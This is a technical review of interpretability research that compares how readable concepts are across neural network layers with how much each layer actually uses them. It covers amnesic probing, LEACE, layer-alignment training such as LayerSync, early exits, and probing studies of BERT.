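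A perfect probe score at a layer doesn't show that the model uses the concept there. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe score of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. The layer profile therefore has an evenness of exactly 1, but the paper warns against treating the layers as causally equivalent. Changing a single direction at layer 5 had a clear effect of 33.2 percentage points. In another model, BAGEL, probes scored at least 0.999 at every layer, but the same kind of change had no clear effect at the layer tested.

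*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activations into features. It ranked the features by their weight in a probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". The top features in the two rankings overlapped only weakly.

### Deleting a concept from a layer

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced an influential removal test:

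1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations z.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses. For a direction v of length one, this means replacing z with z − (z·v)v.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does little better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network and measure how much its output gets worse.

As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They first applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per token, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With nothing deleted, it did so 94% of the time.

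| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
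| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT apparently uses part-of-speech information at this depth, since deleting it does far more damage than deleting random directions. Phrase boundaries can also be read at this depth, but deleting them does no harm. We can learn little about syntactic relations from this test, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model.

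Later methods delete much less. *LEACE* (2023) changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every class, so that no linear classifier can beat guessing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares LEACE with the original method and with mean projection, which deletes one direction per class. These are its results for the 45 part-of-speech tags.

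| Method | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In this rerun, the original method did less damage than random deletion, so it provided no evidence that BERT uses the tags. The gentler methods did provide evidence, but they suggest a much smaller effect. For the 12 broad tags, LEACE lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 21 for the original method.

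### Where deletion does the most damage

Elazar and colleagues also deleted concepts from each layer of BERT in turn. Probes could read the 12 broad tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deleting the tags harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 of 12, where accuracy fell by 41 percentage points. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deletion did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

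The *LEACE* paper repeated the test with the words visible. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while the original method's effect peaked at layer 6. The original method removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so much of the damage at layer 6 may be unrelated to parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the damage caused by random deletions of the same size, which may be why they found the peak at layer 11 even with the original method.

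Deleting parts of speech from an early layer of BERT may do little damage because later layers can work them out again from neighbouring words or from traces that a linear method misses. The peak at layer 11 therefore doesn't prove that BERT uses parts of speech mainly there. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the tags from one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored 6 to 13 percentage points below their usual accuracy. After deletions in the second half of the network, the gap was 17 to 46 points.

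To prevent such repairs, the *LEACE* paper also deleted part-of-speech information at every layer at once. In Pythia-6.9B, the prediction error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text, while random deletion raised it only to 0.66. A cruder deletion method gave 4.17, which would have exaggerated the concept's importance. A model could reach 2.66 using only token frequencies, so the LEACE deletion probably disrupted other computations too. Deleting a concept everywhere gives one number for the whole network, so it can't produce a layer profile.

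### How well probe scores predict importance

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion across their six properties. But some properties are much easier to guess than others. If the accuracies in the table are rescaled so that guessing scores zero, the rank correlation becomes 0.60. Six properties are too few to distinguish even this value from zero. Ranking the properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted, so the damage may partly reflect the size of each deletion.

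Chess allows a more direct measure of importance, because researchers can test whether a program plays worse without a concept. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the neural network of Stockfish 15.1, a leading chess program, six times, each time leaving out all positions that contained one concept. They then played 9,000 games between each new version and the regular one. Playing strength fell by 31.6 Elo points when they left out positions where only one side has a queen, 21.7 for the bishop pair, 10.0 for the knight pair, and 1.8 for having five pawns on dark squares, which they chose as an irrelevant concept.

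At the one layer tested, probe accuracy correlated with importance at 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly the same probe accuracy, although the bishop pair was about twice as important. Using the best probe to predict each concept's Elo loss from the other five concepts gave an average error of 8.8 points. Guessing the average loss of the other five gave an error of 10.2 points, so the probe added little.

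A better predictor was how far probe accuracy fell when the network was trained without the concept. With the best probe, the drop had a correlation of 0.92 with importance and an average error of 3.7 points. But measuring it requires retraining the network for each concept, and the Elo loss describes the whole network rather than one layer.

### Keeping only what the output needs

Bernas and colleagues took the opposite approach in August 2026. Instead of deleting a chosen concept, they looked for the smallest part of a layer that preserves the model's output, and repeated the search at successive checkpoints:

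1. Split the layer's activations into components, a ≈ b + Σ uᵢvᵢ. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, uᵢ is the component's strength for a particular input, and b is a constant.
2. Give each component a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1. These weights form a mask, and the masked activations are b + Σ zᵢuᵢvᵢ.
3. Find the weights that minimise a preservation error plus 0.001·Σ zᵢ. The second term makes it costly to keep components.
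4. On new text, put the masked activations into the original model and measure how much its predictions change.

The preservation error in step 3 can measure the change in either the activations or the model's output. Suppose component A has a variance of 100 and component B has a variance of 1, but the later layers depend only on B. A mask chosen to preserve the activations keeps A and drops B, since this loses only about 1% of the variance. If the mask is chosen to preserve the output instead, it keeps B and drops A, which removes about 99% of the variance without changing the output.

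The study covered Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, OLMo-1B, EuroBERT-210M and 610M, and ModernCamemBERT. It used eight checkpoints per model, six depths and four ways of splitting the activations. At each depth, the researchers replaced only what the feed-forward part of one block adds to the residual stream. The table gives medians over the seven models.

| What the mask preserves | Capacity kept | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Error in the activations |
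|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| The predictions of a simple readout | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's output | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.959 |

Capacity is the sum of the weights divided by the number of components. The masks for the output kept from 0.6% of capacity in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in Pythia-70M. The simple readout resembles a probe, so its high figure suggests that much of what can be read from these activations is unnecessary for the output.

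The gap between 6.6% and 73.0% partly depends on the method. The masks for the output changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the masks for the activations, so they kept less. Both used a penalty of 0.001, although the errors it was added to have different scales. A fairer comparison would adjust the penalties until both sets of masks changed the predictions equally.

Replacing every activation with its average would give an activation error of 1, so an error of 0.959 means that hardly any of the variation remained. The output may therefore depend very little on any single feed-forward part, since the residual stream still carries everything else. No component was kept at more than half weight in 21% of the masks for the output in OLMo-1B and 31% of those in ModernCamemBERT. Replacing the activations with their average would show how much the few retained components contribute.

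Bernas and colleagues correlated the change in the model's predictions with checkpoint order and layer depth, and found no common pattern over training or depth. The ranges below cover all three kinds of mask.

| Model | Correlation with checkpoint | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three sizes | 0.83 to 1.00 | −0.09 to 0.14 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| EuroBERT-210M | −0.79 to −0.62 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

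In the Pythia models, masking disturbed the output more as training went on, about equally at all depths. The masks for the output also grew by 25 to 32 percentage points of capacity between the first and last checkpoints, so producing the output came to require more components. In the other four models, these masks changed by at most 3 points. EuroBERT-210M became less sensitive to masking during training, and its deeper layers were the most sensitive.

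The researchers also measured how widely the disturbance was spread over the six depths, using the effective number of layers divided by six. Between the first and last checkpoints, this value fell in five of the seven models for masks that preserve the output, but rose in five for masks that preserve the activations. The two trends went in opposite directions in all three Pythia models. Most of the changes for the output masks were small, and the largest was a fall of 0.23 in Pythia-410M, equivalent to 1.4 of the six layers.

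These components don't have to match concepts that people can name, since a component might mix several concepts or contain only part of one. The researchers also found new components at each checkpoint without matching them to the old ones. The profiles therefore describe how much of a layer the output depends on, but not where the model uses a concept such as part of speech. The earliest checkpoints were at step 1,000 or later, so the study also does not cover the period when Concept Energy peaked for many concepts.

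### Change and importance after fine-tuning

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared how much each layer changes during fine-tuning with how much it matters for the new task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, using two data sets for each task.

To measure change, the researchers compared each layer's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, before and after fine-tuning. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, where an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. The method corrupts the input, for example by masking the word "tedious" in a film review, and uses gradients to estimate how much the resulting change along each edge would affect the model's preference for the right answer. They then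 took the 400 most important edges and added up their scores by layer.

Importance had a lower normalised entropy over layers than attention change in every model and task, so it was concentrated in fewer layers. Its entropy was between 0.40 and 0.74, which corresponds to about 3.0 to 7.8 effective layers in a 16-layer network. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones.

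Li and colleagues checked the gradient estimates by replacing the signals on the top 400 edges with those from corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges matter more, but the large effect of random edges suggests that other edges matter too.

The cut-off at 400 edges may also exaggerate the concentration. Every edge below it counts as zero, which can leave some layers with no importance, while the measure of attention change includes every head. Fine-tuning also changed the activations most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, so not every kind of change was widely spread.

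### Evenness of readability and evenness of use

A concept can be evenly readable across layers but used much more in some than in others. Suppose a concept has a probe score of 0.85 at each of four layers, but deleting it from those layers lowers accuracy by 1, 1, 3 and 15 percentage points respectively. Evenness is 1 for the probe scores and 0.58 for the accuracy drops. An evenness value therefore needs to be reported with the type of score used to calculate it, and a high value for probe scores doesn't show that the concept matters at every layer.

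Evenness can also mislead when it is calculated from how much performance drops after a concept is deleted at each layer. It can be high even when only one block uses the concept. Suppose layer 1 of a 24-layer network computes a concept, only the block at layer 13 uses it, and no layer can repair a deletion. Deleting the concept from the residual stream after any of the first 12 layers reduces performance by the same amount, and deleting it later doesn't reduce it at all. The evenness of these drops is 0.78. The sharp change between layers 12 and 13 locates the block that uses the concept, much as a gain profile locates the layer that makes a concept readable.

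If later layers can repair deletions made in earlier layers, the measured drops in performance shift towards the output, and the concept's use may look more concentrated than it is. Deleting the concept only from the input to one block, while leaving the residual stream intact, would isolate that block's use of it. But if two blocks use the concept for the same function, deleting it from either one's input may barely affect performance, because the other block still performs that function.

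## What happens when layers are made more alike

To learn whether spreading concepts evenly across layers makes a network better, researchers have to change the spread and see what else changes, because measuring a finished network can't show cause and effect. Several teams have run experiments close to this by training networks to have more similar layers.

### The case for an even spread

One reason to want a concept to be readable at many layers is redundancy. If a fault hides the concept at one layer, it may still be readable at another. If four layers each failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together only 0.01% of the time. Real layers offer less protection because each one computes from the layers before it, so an error at layer 1 can reach all the others.

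Early exits are another reason to make layers more alike. If a middle layer can already produce the right answer for an easy input, the network can stop there and save computing time. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) also suggests training one network and cutting it to different depths for devices with different amounts of memory. Someone reusing the network for a new task would also have less need to search for the right layer.

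However, the similarity of layers differs from how evenly concept scores are spread across them. Two layers can represent stripes equally well along perpendicular directions, and nearly identical layers can both fail to represent them. Most of the experiments change how similar the layers are, so they test evenness only indirectly.

### Training weak layers towards strong ones

*LayerSync* (Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues, 2025) rewards similarity between two layers of a diffusion model, whereas Khan and colleagues' regulariser rewarded variety among a network's concepts. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Object classes become easier to read from their layers with depth, up to a peak shortly before the last layers, which turn the representation back into image data. LayerSync uses a layer near this peak as a target for an earlier,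 weaker one.

For an early layer k and a deeper layer k′, the total loss is

L = L_denoise − λ · (average cosine similarity between the activations of k and k′).

L_denoise is the model's usual training error, and the average covers all the patches of the image. With λ = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, raising the similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.08. The extra term treats the deeper layer's activations as fixed, so it changes only the weights up to layer k. Otherwise the network could also increase the similarity by making the deeper layer worse.

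Haghighi and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better.

| Model | Layers | Epochs | FID, standard | FID, LayerSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B/2 | 12 | 80 | 36.19 | 30.00 |
| SiT-L/2 | 24 | 80 | 21.41 | 14.83 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 28 | 80 | 17.97 | 11.24 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 28 | 800 | 8.99 | 6.87 |

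LayerSync's relative improvement for the largest model shrank from 37.5% at 80 epochs to 23.6% at 800, so part of the benefit is faster learning. LayerSync also improved models that generate audio, video and human movement.

The researchers compared the layers of two versions of SiT-XL/2 that produced equally good images, one trained with LayerSync for 160 epochs and a standard one trained for 1,400. Averaged over the layers, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying objects was 32.4% higher with LayerSync, and its score at segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) was 63.3% higher. Segmentation is the better test of transfer, because the classification images came from a subset of ImageNet, which both models had trained on.

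These averages don't show whether the profile became more even. Suppose four layers score 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying every score by 1.325 raises the mean by 32.5% and leaves evenness at 0.95. Changing the scores to 0.45, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.49 raises the mean by the same amount, but evenness rises to 0.99 and the best layer improves only from 0.60 to 0.63. Haghighi and colleagues describe the real profile as more homogeneous, but they don't report a measure of spread.

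With LayerSync, the best layer's score clearly exceeded the best score in the standard model, and the peak often moved to the layer that served as the target. LayerSync therefore did more than raise weak layers' scores to the existing maximum. Someone who needs only one good layer would also benefit, so it is hard to attribute the gains to evenness across layers.

The two models in this comparison made equally good images, although one had layers that were much more informative in the sense of being readable. Readability therefore can't determine image quality on its own, even if LayerSync improves both when training time is equal.

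### Is similarity the cause?

Getting the full gain depended on which layer the similarity was to. The results below are for SiT-XL/2 after 80 epochs, in separate runs with larger batches.

| Layer trained | Target layer | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.53 |
| 6 | 7 | 23.92 |
| 6 | 9 | 23.31 |
| 6 | 18 | 15.39 |
| 11 | 23 | 19.97 |
| 15 | 23 | 23.03 |

Layer 7 was a poor target for layer 6, perhaps because neighbouring layers are already similar and the extra term had little to change. Layer 23 was also a worse target than layer 18, probably because the last layers specialise in producing image data. In the 24-layer SiT-L/2, aligning various layers with layer 20 gave FIDs of 30.57 to 32.62, compared with 19.17 for the best pair. *SRA 2* (2026), which aligns a diffusion model's layers with features from a separate image compressor, also found that results gradually worsened as it aligned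 deeper layers. The paper suggests that alignment there may disrupt the refinement of fine details.

Haghighi and colleagues think LayerSync starts a virtuous cycle, in which better early layers give the deeper ones better input, and the deeper ones then become better targets for the early layers. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. A more direct test would take the targets from an old checkpoint, so they couldn't improve along with the network.

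Doubling the learning rate of the first eight layers, a simpler change, lowered FID from 26.53 to 19.24, while LayerSync lowered it to 16.03. The higher learning rate therefore gave about 70% of LayerSync's improvement without any similarity term. The two methods probably work differently, since gradients were smaller than usual with LayerSync. Even so, early layers in the standard model seem to learn too slowly, and making layers more similar is only one way to improve their training.

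Between steps 100,000 and 600,000, segmentation scores rose at every layer, but the differences between layers kept roughly the same pattern. LayerSync apparently sets this pattern early in training.

### One classifier for every layer

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu's method, aligned training, gives each layer a reason to be useful by itself. An image classifier normally applies its final classifier, W, only to the last layer's activations. Aligned training applies the same W to every layer and adds up the errors:

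L_aligned = Σ λ_l · error(W h_l, y), with λ_l = 2l/(L(L + 1)).

Here h_l is the list of activations at layer l, y is the correct class and L is the number of layers. The weights λ_l add up to 1 and increase with depth, from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.154 at the last in a 12-layer network. Because the same classifier has to work on every layer's activations, the activations become more similar across layers.

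Jiang and colleagues alternated between this combined loss and the ordinary last-layer loss from one training step to the next, because earlier work had reported that training on the combined loss alone harms the last layer. Averaged over all steps, the last of 12 layers still gets 58% of the weight. When they gave all layers equal weight in the combined loss, the early layers improved but the last one got worse. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between useful early layers and good final outputs.

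Making the layers more alike considerably raised accuracy in the early and middle layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 12-layer network with more similar layers came close to its full training accuracy at about layer 7, while a standard network needed all 12 layers. The harder ImageNet images required more layers. The researchers then let the network stop as soon as it was confident enough.

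| Training on ImageNet | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.28% | None |
| Aligned, one shared classifier | 77.96% | 1.36 times |
| A separate classifier at each layer | 78.32% | 1.42 times |

The early exits lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Separate classifiers did slightly better on both measures, so the main advantage of a shared classifier is that it needs fewer weights. For GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, sharing one classifier would reduce the model's total parameter count by 78% compared with having a separate classifier at every layer.

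Early layers may improve partly because the format of their information changes. In a standard network, layer 5 may contain the right information in directions that a new probe could use but the final classifier can't. To test transfer, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze them and fitted a new linear classifier to CIFAR-10 at each layer. The aligned network still did better across the layers, so the change of format doesn't explain all of the improvement. Both data sets consist of labelled photographs of objects, though, so the result might not hold for a very different task.

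Jiang and colleagues also tried adding the cosine similarity between each layer and the last layer to the ordinary loss. This barely improved the early layers. They suspect that similarity alone, unlike the classification error, doesn't push activations to separate the classes. LayerSync's success with cosine similarity is consistent with this, because LayerSync aligns one chosen pair of layers, avoids the last ones and trains a generative model.

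### Early exits in newer language models

Early exits have become less promising in many recent language models not trained for them. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing no more than about 5% accuracy. Their test gave each model an artificial advantage by using advance knowledge of how closely each layer's output matched the final one.

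| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even Llama2-7B skipped only about 1.5 of its 32 layers on the general knowledge test. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception to the trend, since it is newer than both Llama models but skipped the most. Wei and colleagues also found more potential for skipping layers in larger models and less in models trained further as assistants.

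Training seems to make early exits harder. Over successive checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the last one, and by step 143,000 similarity was low throughout the middle of the network. The test applied the model's final readout directly to the middle layers, as in aligned training. A low score therefore shows that ordinary training doesn't put the answer in a form that allows an early exit, though the middle layers may still contain the answer.

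Developers can train a language model to provide that form. *SOLO* (2026) trains a model in separate modules that share one readout. In small test models, the readout's top prediction matched a conventionally trained model's about 60% to 75% of the time from the first module on. For three other training methods, agreement stayed at about 10% to 25% until the last module.

A model can exit too early. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a version of T5-large, a text-generating model, that scored almost zero when it used only a few early layers. With early exits, it also produced abnormally long sentences, so it took longer overall. The thesis therefore ruled out exits at the first few layers.

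### Making the scores even without changing the network

GCAV, short for global concept activation vector, evens out TCAV scores, which often vary from layer to layer. He and colleagues start with a separate CAV for each layer of a trained image classifier and combine them:

1. Train an autoencoder for each layer that compresses its CAVs, so that those from all layers have the same length.
2. Train a small network to bring the compressed CAVs for one concept closer together and move them away from CAVs computed from random images.
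3. Combine the results into one global vector, using learned attention between layers followed by an average.
4. Convert the global vector back into a direction at each layer and use these directions to compute new TCAV scores.

The training in step 3 combines the variance of the new TCAV scores across layers with a consistency term, which penalises directions that differ too much from the layers' own. The variance has three times the weight of the consistency term.

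The scores became much more even, as these results for the class "zebra" show.

| Network and concept | Coefficient of variation | Range ratio | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet, dotted | 0.470 → 0.051 | 1.576 → 0.161 | 0.463 → 0.373 |
| GoogleNet, striped | 0.236 → 0.060 | 0.664 → 0.200 | 0.783 → 0.699 |
| ResNet50V2, dotted | 0.135 → 0.096 | 0.426 → 0.376 | 0.470 → 0.479 |
| MobileNetV2, striped | 0.241 → 0.029 | 0.832 → 0.083 | 0.601 → 0.600 |

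GCAV changes only the directions used in the test. It leaves the networks' weights untouched, so every activation and prediction is the same before and after. Because GCAV trains those directions partly to reduce the variance that the table reports, these results are not evidence that the networks represent dots or stripes evenly. Suppose a concept has TCAV scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 at four layers. Replacing the four directions with others that all score 0.6 would lower the coefficient of variation from 0.37 to zero without changing the network.

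Similar scores across layers can be uninformative. Without the consistency terms, the scores collapse to about 0.5 at every layer, whatever the concept. The method may also hide real differences between layers, since Nicolson and colleagues' results suggest that CAVs from different layers capture different parts of a concept.

GCAV may still be useful as a more stable way to explain a network. He et al. altered the example images for "dotted" to make the concept look more important to the class "zebra". At the layer under attack, the ordinary TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score with GCAV rose from 0.38 to 0.49. GCAV protected the average over all layers less well. That average rose from 0.37 to 0.53 with GCAV and from 0.46 to 0.75 without it.

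### Can similar layers waste depth?

The main objection to making layers alike is that a layer which repeats the one before it uses computing time without adding anything. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found an extreme case in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by a form of denoising. Runs of 15 or more of its early layers were almost identical, and more of their weights could be removed than is usual for early layers. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) found only limited gains in models that run the same layers more than once. It attributes this to the low diversity of their layers, but it compares existing models and doesn't vary diversity separately from other factors.

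High similarity doesn't prove a layer is redundant, however. Suppose a residual stream vector has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after is 10/√101, or about 0.995. Yet the small addition could contain everything a probe needs to detect stripes, raising the concept's score from 0 to 1.

Haghighi and colleagues tested redundancy by removing layers 9, 11, 13 and 15 from SiT-XL/2. In the LayerSync version, they had aligned layer 7 with layer 16, so all four removed layers lay between the aligned ones.

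| Model | FID, complete | FID, four layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.03 | 211.66 |
| LayerSync | 25.72 | 55.07 |

LayerSync made the network far more tolerant of losing layers, which supports the argument for redundancy. But removing them still more than doubled FID, and the shortened network did worse than the complete standard one, so the removed layers were still useful. Haghighi and colleagues also report that removing layers from a trained model was no better than training a smaller one from scratch.

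Another approach is to even out how much each layer changes its input, without making the layers represent the same things. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured this change as (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between a layer's input and output. In many language models, the middle layers change their input little and the last layer changes it a lot. This jump at the last layer grows during training. In Pythia-1B, the last layer's value exceeded the previous layer's by 0.010 after 20% of training and by 0.112 at the end.

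Training new models with a penalty on these changes, usually with more weight on later layers, improved their average score over nine language tasks at all three model sizes.

| Parameters | Standard | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 billion | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4 billion | 60.2 | 60.8 |

The gains are small, and removing the jump may not have caused them. In the 170-million-parameter model, a penalty with equal weight on every layer left a small jump and gave a score of 48.3. Two versions that removed the jump completely scored 48.0.

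The penalty also didn't make all layers change their input by equal amounts. In the largest model, the change at layer 14 rose only from 0.036 to 0.040, while the change at the last layer, which had been the largest, fell from 0.076 to 0.002. Shibata and colleagues also found a large jump in a LayerSkip model, whose developers had trained every layer to predict the next word. Layers can therefore all learn to produce predictions and still change their input by very different amounts.

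## Where information concentrates in trained networks

The argument for concentration assumes that layers specialise. An image classifier must turn pixels into a class, and each layer can hold only so much information, so keeping every earlier result easy to read might leave less room for the next computation. A good network should therefore have depths at which a concept is clearest, and the concept may fade once later layers no longer use it. LayerSync's image generators improved when their layers became more alike, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. Trained networks might still tend to concentrate concepts, and researchers can check this by observing them.

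Some of the available scores concern concepts, such as parts of speech. Others concern class labels (the answers a network learned to output) or geometry (how a layer's activations spread out, regardless of what they represent). A peak in one kind of score doesn't imply a peak in the others.

### Class labels

Two studies found the closest match between activations and class labels at different depths. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that the match improved steadily towards the output. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, found that it peaked at a hidden layer. The studies used different networks and measures, and both differences probably affected the results.

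Imani and colleagues arranged a layer's activations in a table with one row per input. A singular value decomposition splits this table into perpendicular patterns over the inputs, u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a singular value σᵢ that measures the pattern's strength. If y lists the labels, coded as +1 and −1, the alignment at a threshold τ is

Alignment(τ) = Σ (uᵢ·y)², summed over the patterns with σᵢ ≥ τ.

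Alignment stays high as τ rises if the labels mostly follow the layer's strongest patterns. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of a circle, and the patterns have singular values of 9.58 and 2.84. Labels that separate the clusters follow the strong pattern, while labels that split each cluster in half follow the weak one. A straight line separates the classes perfectly in both cases, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which pattern the labels follow.

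Alignment affects how quickly a new linear model can learn from the layer. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along each pattern by 1 − ησᵢ², where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 1% of the error remains after ten steps for a pattern with σ = 6, compared with 90% for one with σ = 1.

The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and learned either to tell two handwritten digits apart or to predict a position from CT scan data. After training, each layer was better aligned with the labels than the one before it. This rise came from training. Before training, alignment fell with each layer, probably because each random layer loses some information about the input. But high alignment doesn't prove that a network has learned anything general, since the last hidden layer of a network trained on shuffled labels also became aligned with those labels.

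Imani and colleagues trained a network on a synthetic task of the form "if X is above 0.5, output Y, otherwise output Z", with the variables in one order, such as (A, B, C). They then measured its alignment with a related task that used the same variables in a different order, such as (B, A, C). Alignment with the original task rose in layers closer to the output, but alignment with the related task did not rise consistently. Most concepts, such as "striped" in an image classifier, are more like the related task because the network is not trained to output them.

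Lou and colleagues measured gradients instead of activations. For a layer with weights θ_l in a network with output f, they computed

K_l(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

for every pair of inputs, where the gradients are taken with respect to θ_l only. This value is large when a change to the layer's weights would move the outputs for both inputs in the same direction. The layer's alignment is the normalised similarity, between 0 and 1, of this table of pairs and a table showing which inputs share a label. It estimates how well the network could learn the labels by adjusting that layer alone.

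Their explanation for the peak is that K_l is the product of two factors: the similarity of the activations that reach the layer, and the similarity of the gradients that come back from the output. In a very wide, fully connected network with random weights, both factors lose information about the inputs as signals pass through more layers. What remains in the activations shrinks like 1/l², and what remains in the gradients shrinks like (l/L)³ for layers close to the input of a network with L layers. The two are balanced where

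1/l² = (l/L)³, so l⁵ = L³ and l = L^(3/5).

The theory predicts how the peak's position changes with depth, up to a constant that it doesn't determine. If the constant is 1, the peak is near layer 4 in a ten-layer network and near layer 16 in a 100-layer network, so it is relatively earlier in deeper networks. In trained fully connected networks, the peak moved with depth about as predicted.

The peak was early in fully connected networks, in the middle of VGG19 and close to the end of ResNet18. Its position also depended on the learning rate and batch size. The derivation covers only fully connected networks, and residual connections change how quickly signals fade, so it can't explain the late peak in ResNet18. Networks with higher peaks tended to do better on new data, but the learning rate and batch size could have caused both.

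The two measures are most similar at the last layer. In a network with a single linear output, the gradient that returns to this layer is the same for every input, so K_l depends only on the activations arriving from the layer before. At earlier layers, K_l also depends on the returning gradient. Activations could therefore align better with the labels with each layer while the gradient-based score rises and then falls. Imani and colleagues' networks also had only three hidden layers, which leaves little room for a peak in the middle. Applying both measures to the same deep network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure and how much from network depth.

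### Syntax and meaning in BERT

The best-known evidence on concepts comes from the 2019 study by Tenney and colleagues, who tested eight linguistic tasks on BERT-large, a version of BERT with 24 layers. They kept the model frozen and gave each task a probe that could draw on all the layers through a weighted sum,

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄).

Here h_l is a token's activations at layer l, with layer 0 holding the input vectors, and γ is an overall scale. The mixing weights s_l are positive and add up to 1. The probe learned them together with its other weights, so a large s_l suggests that layer l was especially useful for the task.

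Mixing weights show which layers the probe weights most heavily when it has all of them, but not how many layers it needs. To find that number, the researchers used their cumulative probes, adding one layer at a time and measuring the improvement on separate sentences.

Both measures put the tasks in roughly the order that older language software used: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, and both the weights and the gains had a high KL divergence from uniform. Semantic information was generally more spread out. For two semantic tasks (classifying the relation between two things and describing the properties of a participant in an event), the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the cumulative probes kept improving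 across nearly all the layers.

For many tasks, the largest gains in probe score came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues. For example, a probe given only the input vectors identified parts of speech correctly 89% of the time. The highest weights tended to fall at or just after the last layer that improved the score, so they may show where the network resolves the difficult examples.

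The order also holds only on average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the 12-layer BERT-base model classified Toronto as a city at earlier layers. At later layers, once the probes could identify Toronto as what "he" smoked, the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team. The role influenced the entity type here, although entity types usually become readable before roles.

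Tenney and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the spread of semantic information across layers. Meaning may be inherently harder to locate, or BERT may represent these distinctions poorly. The tasks also differ in how they group examples. A task that combines several types of relation could look evenly spread across layers even if each type peaked at a different layer.

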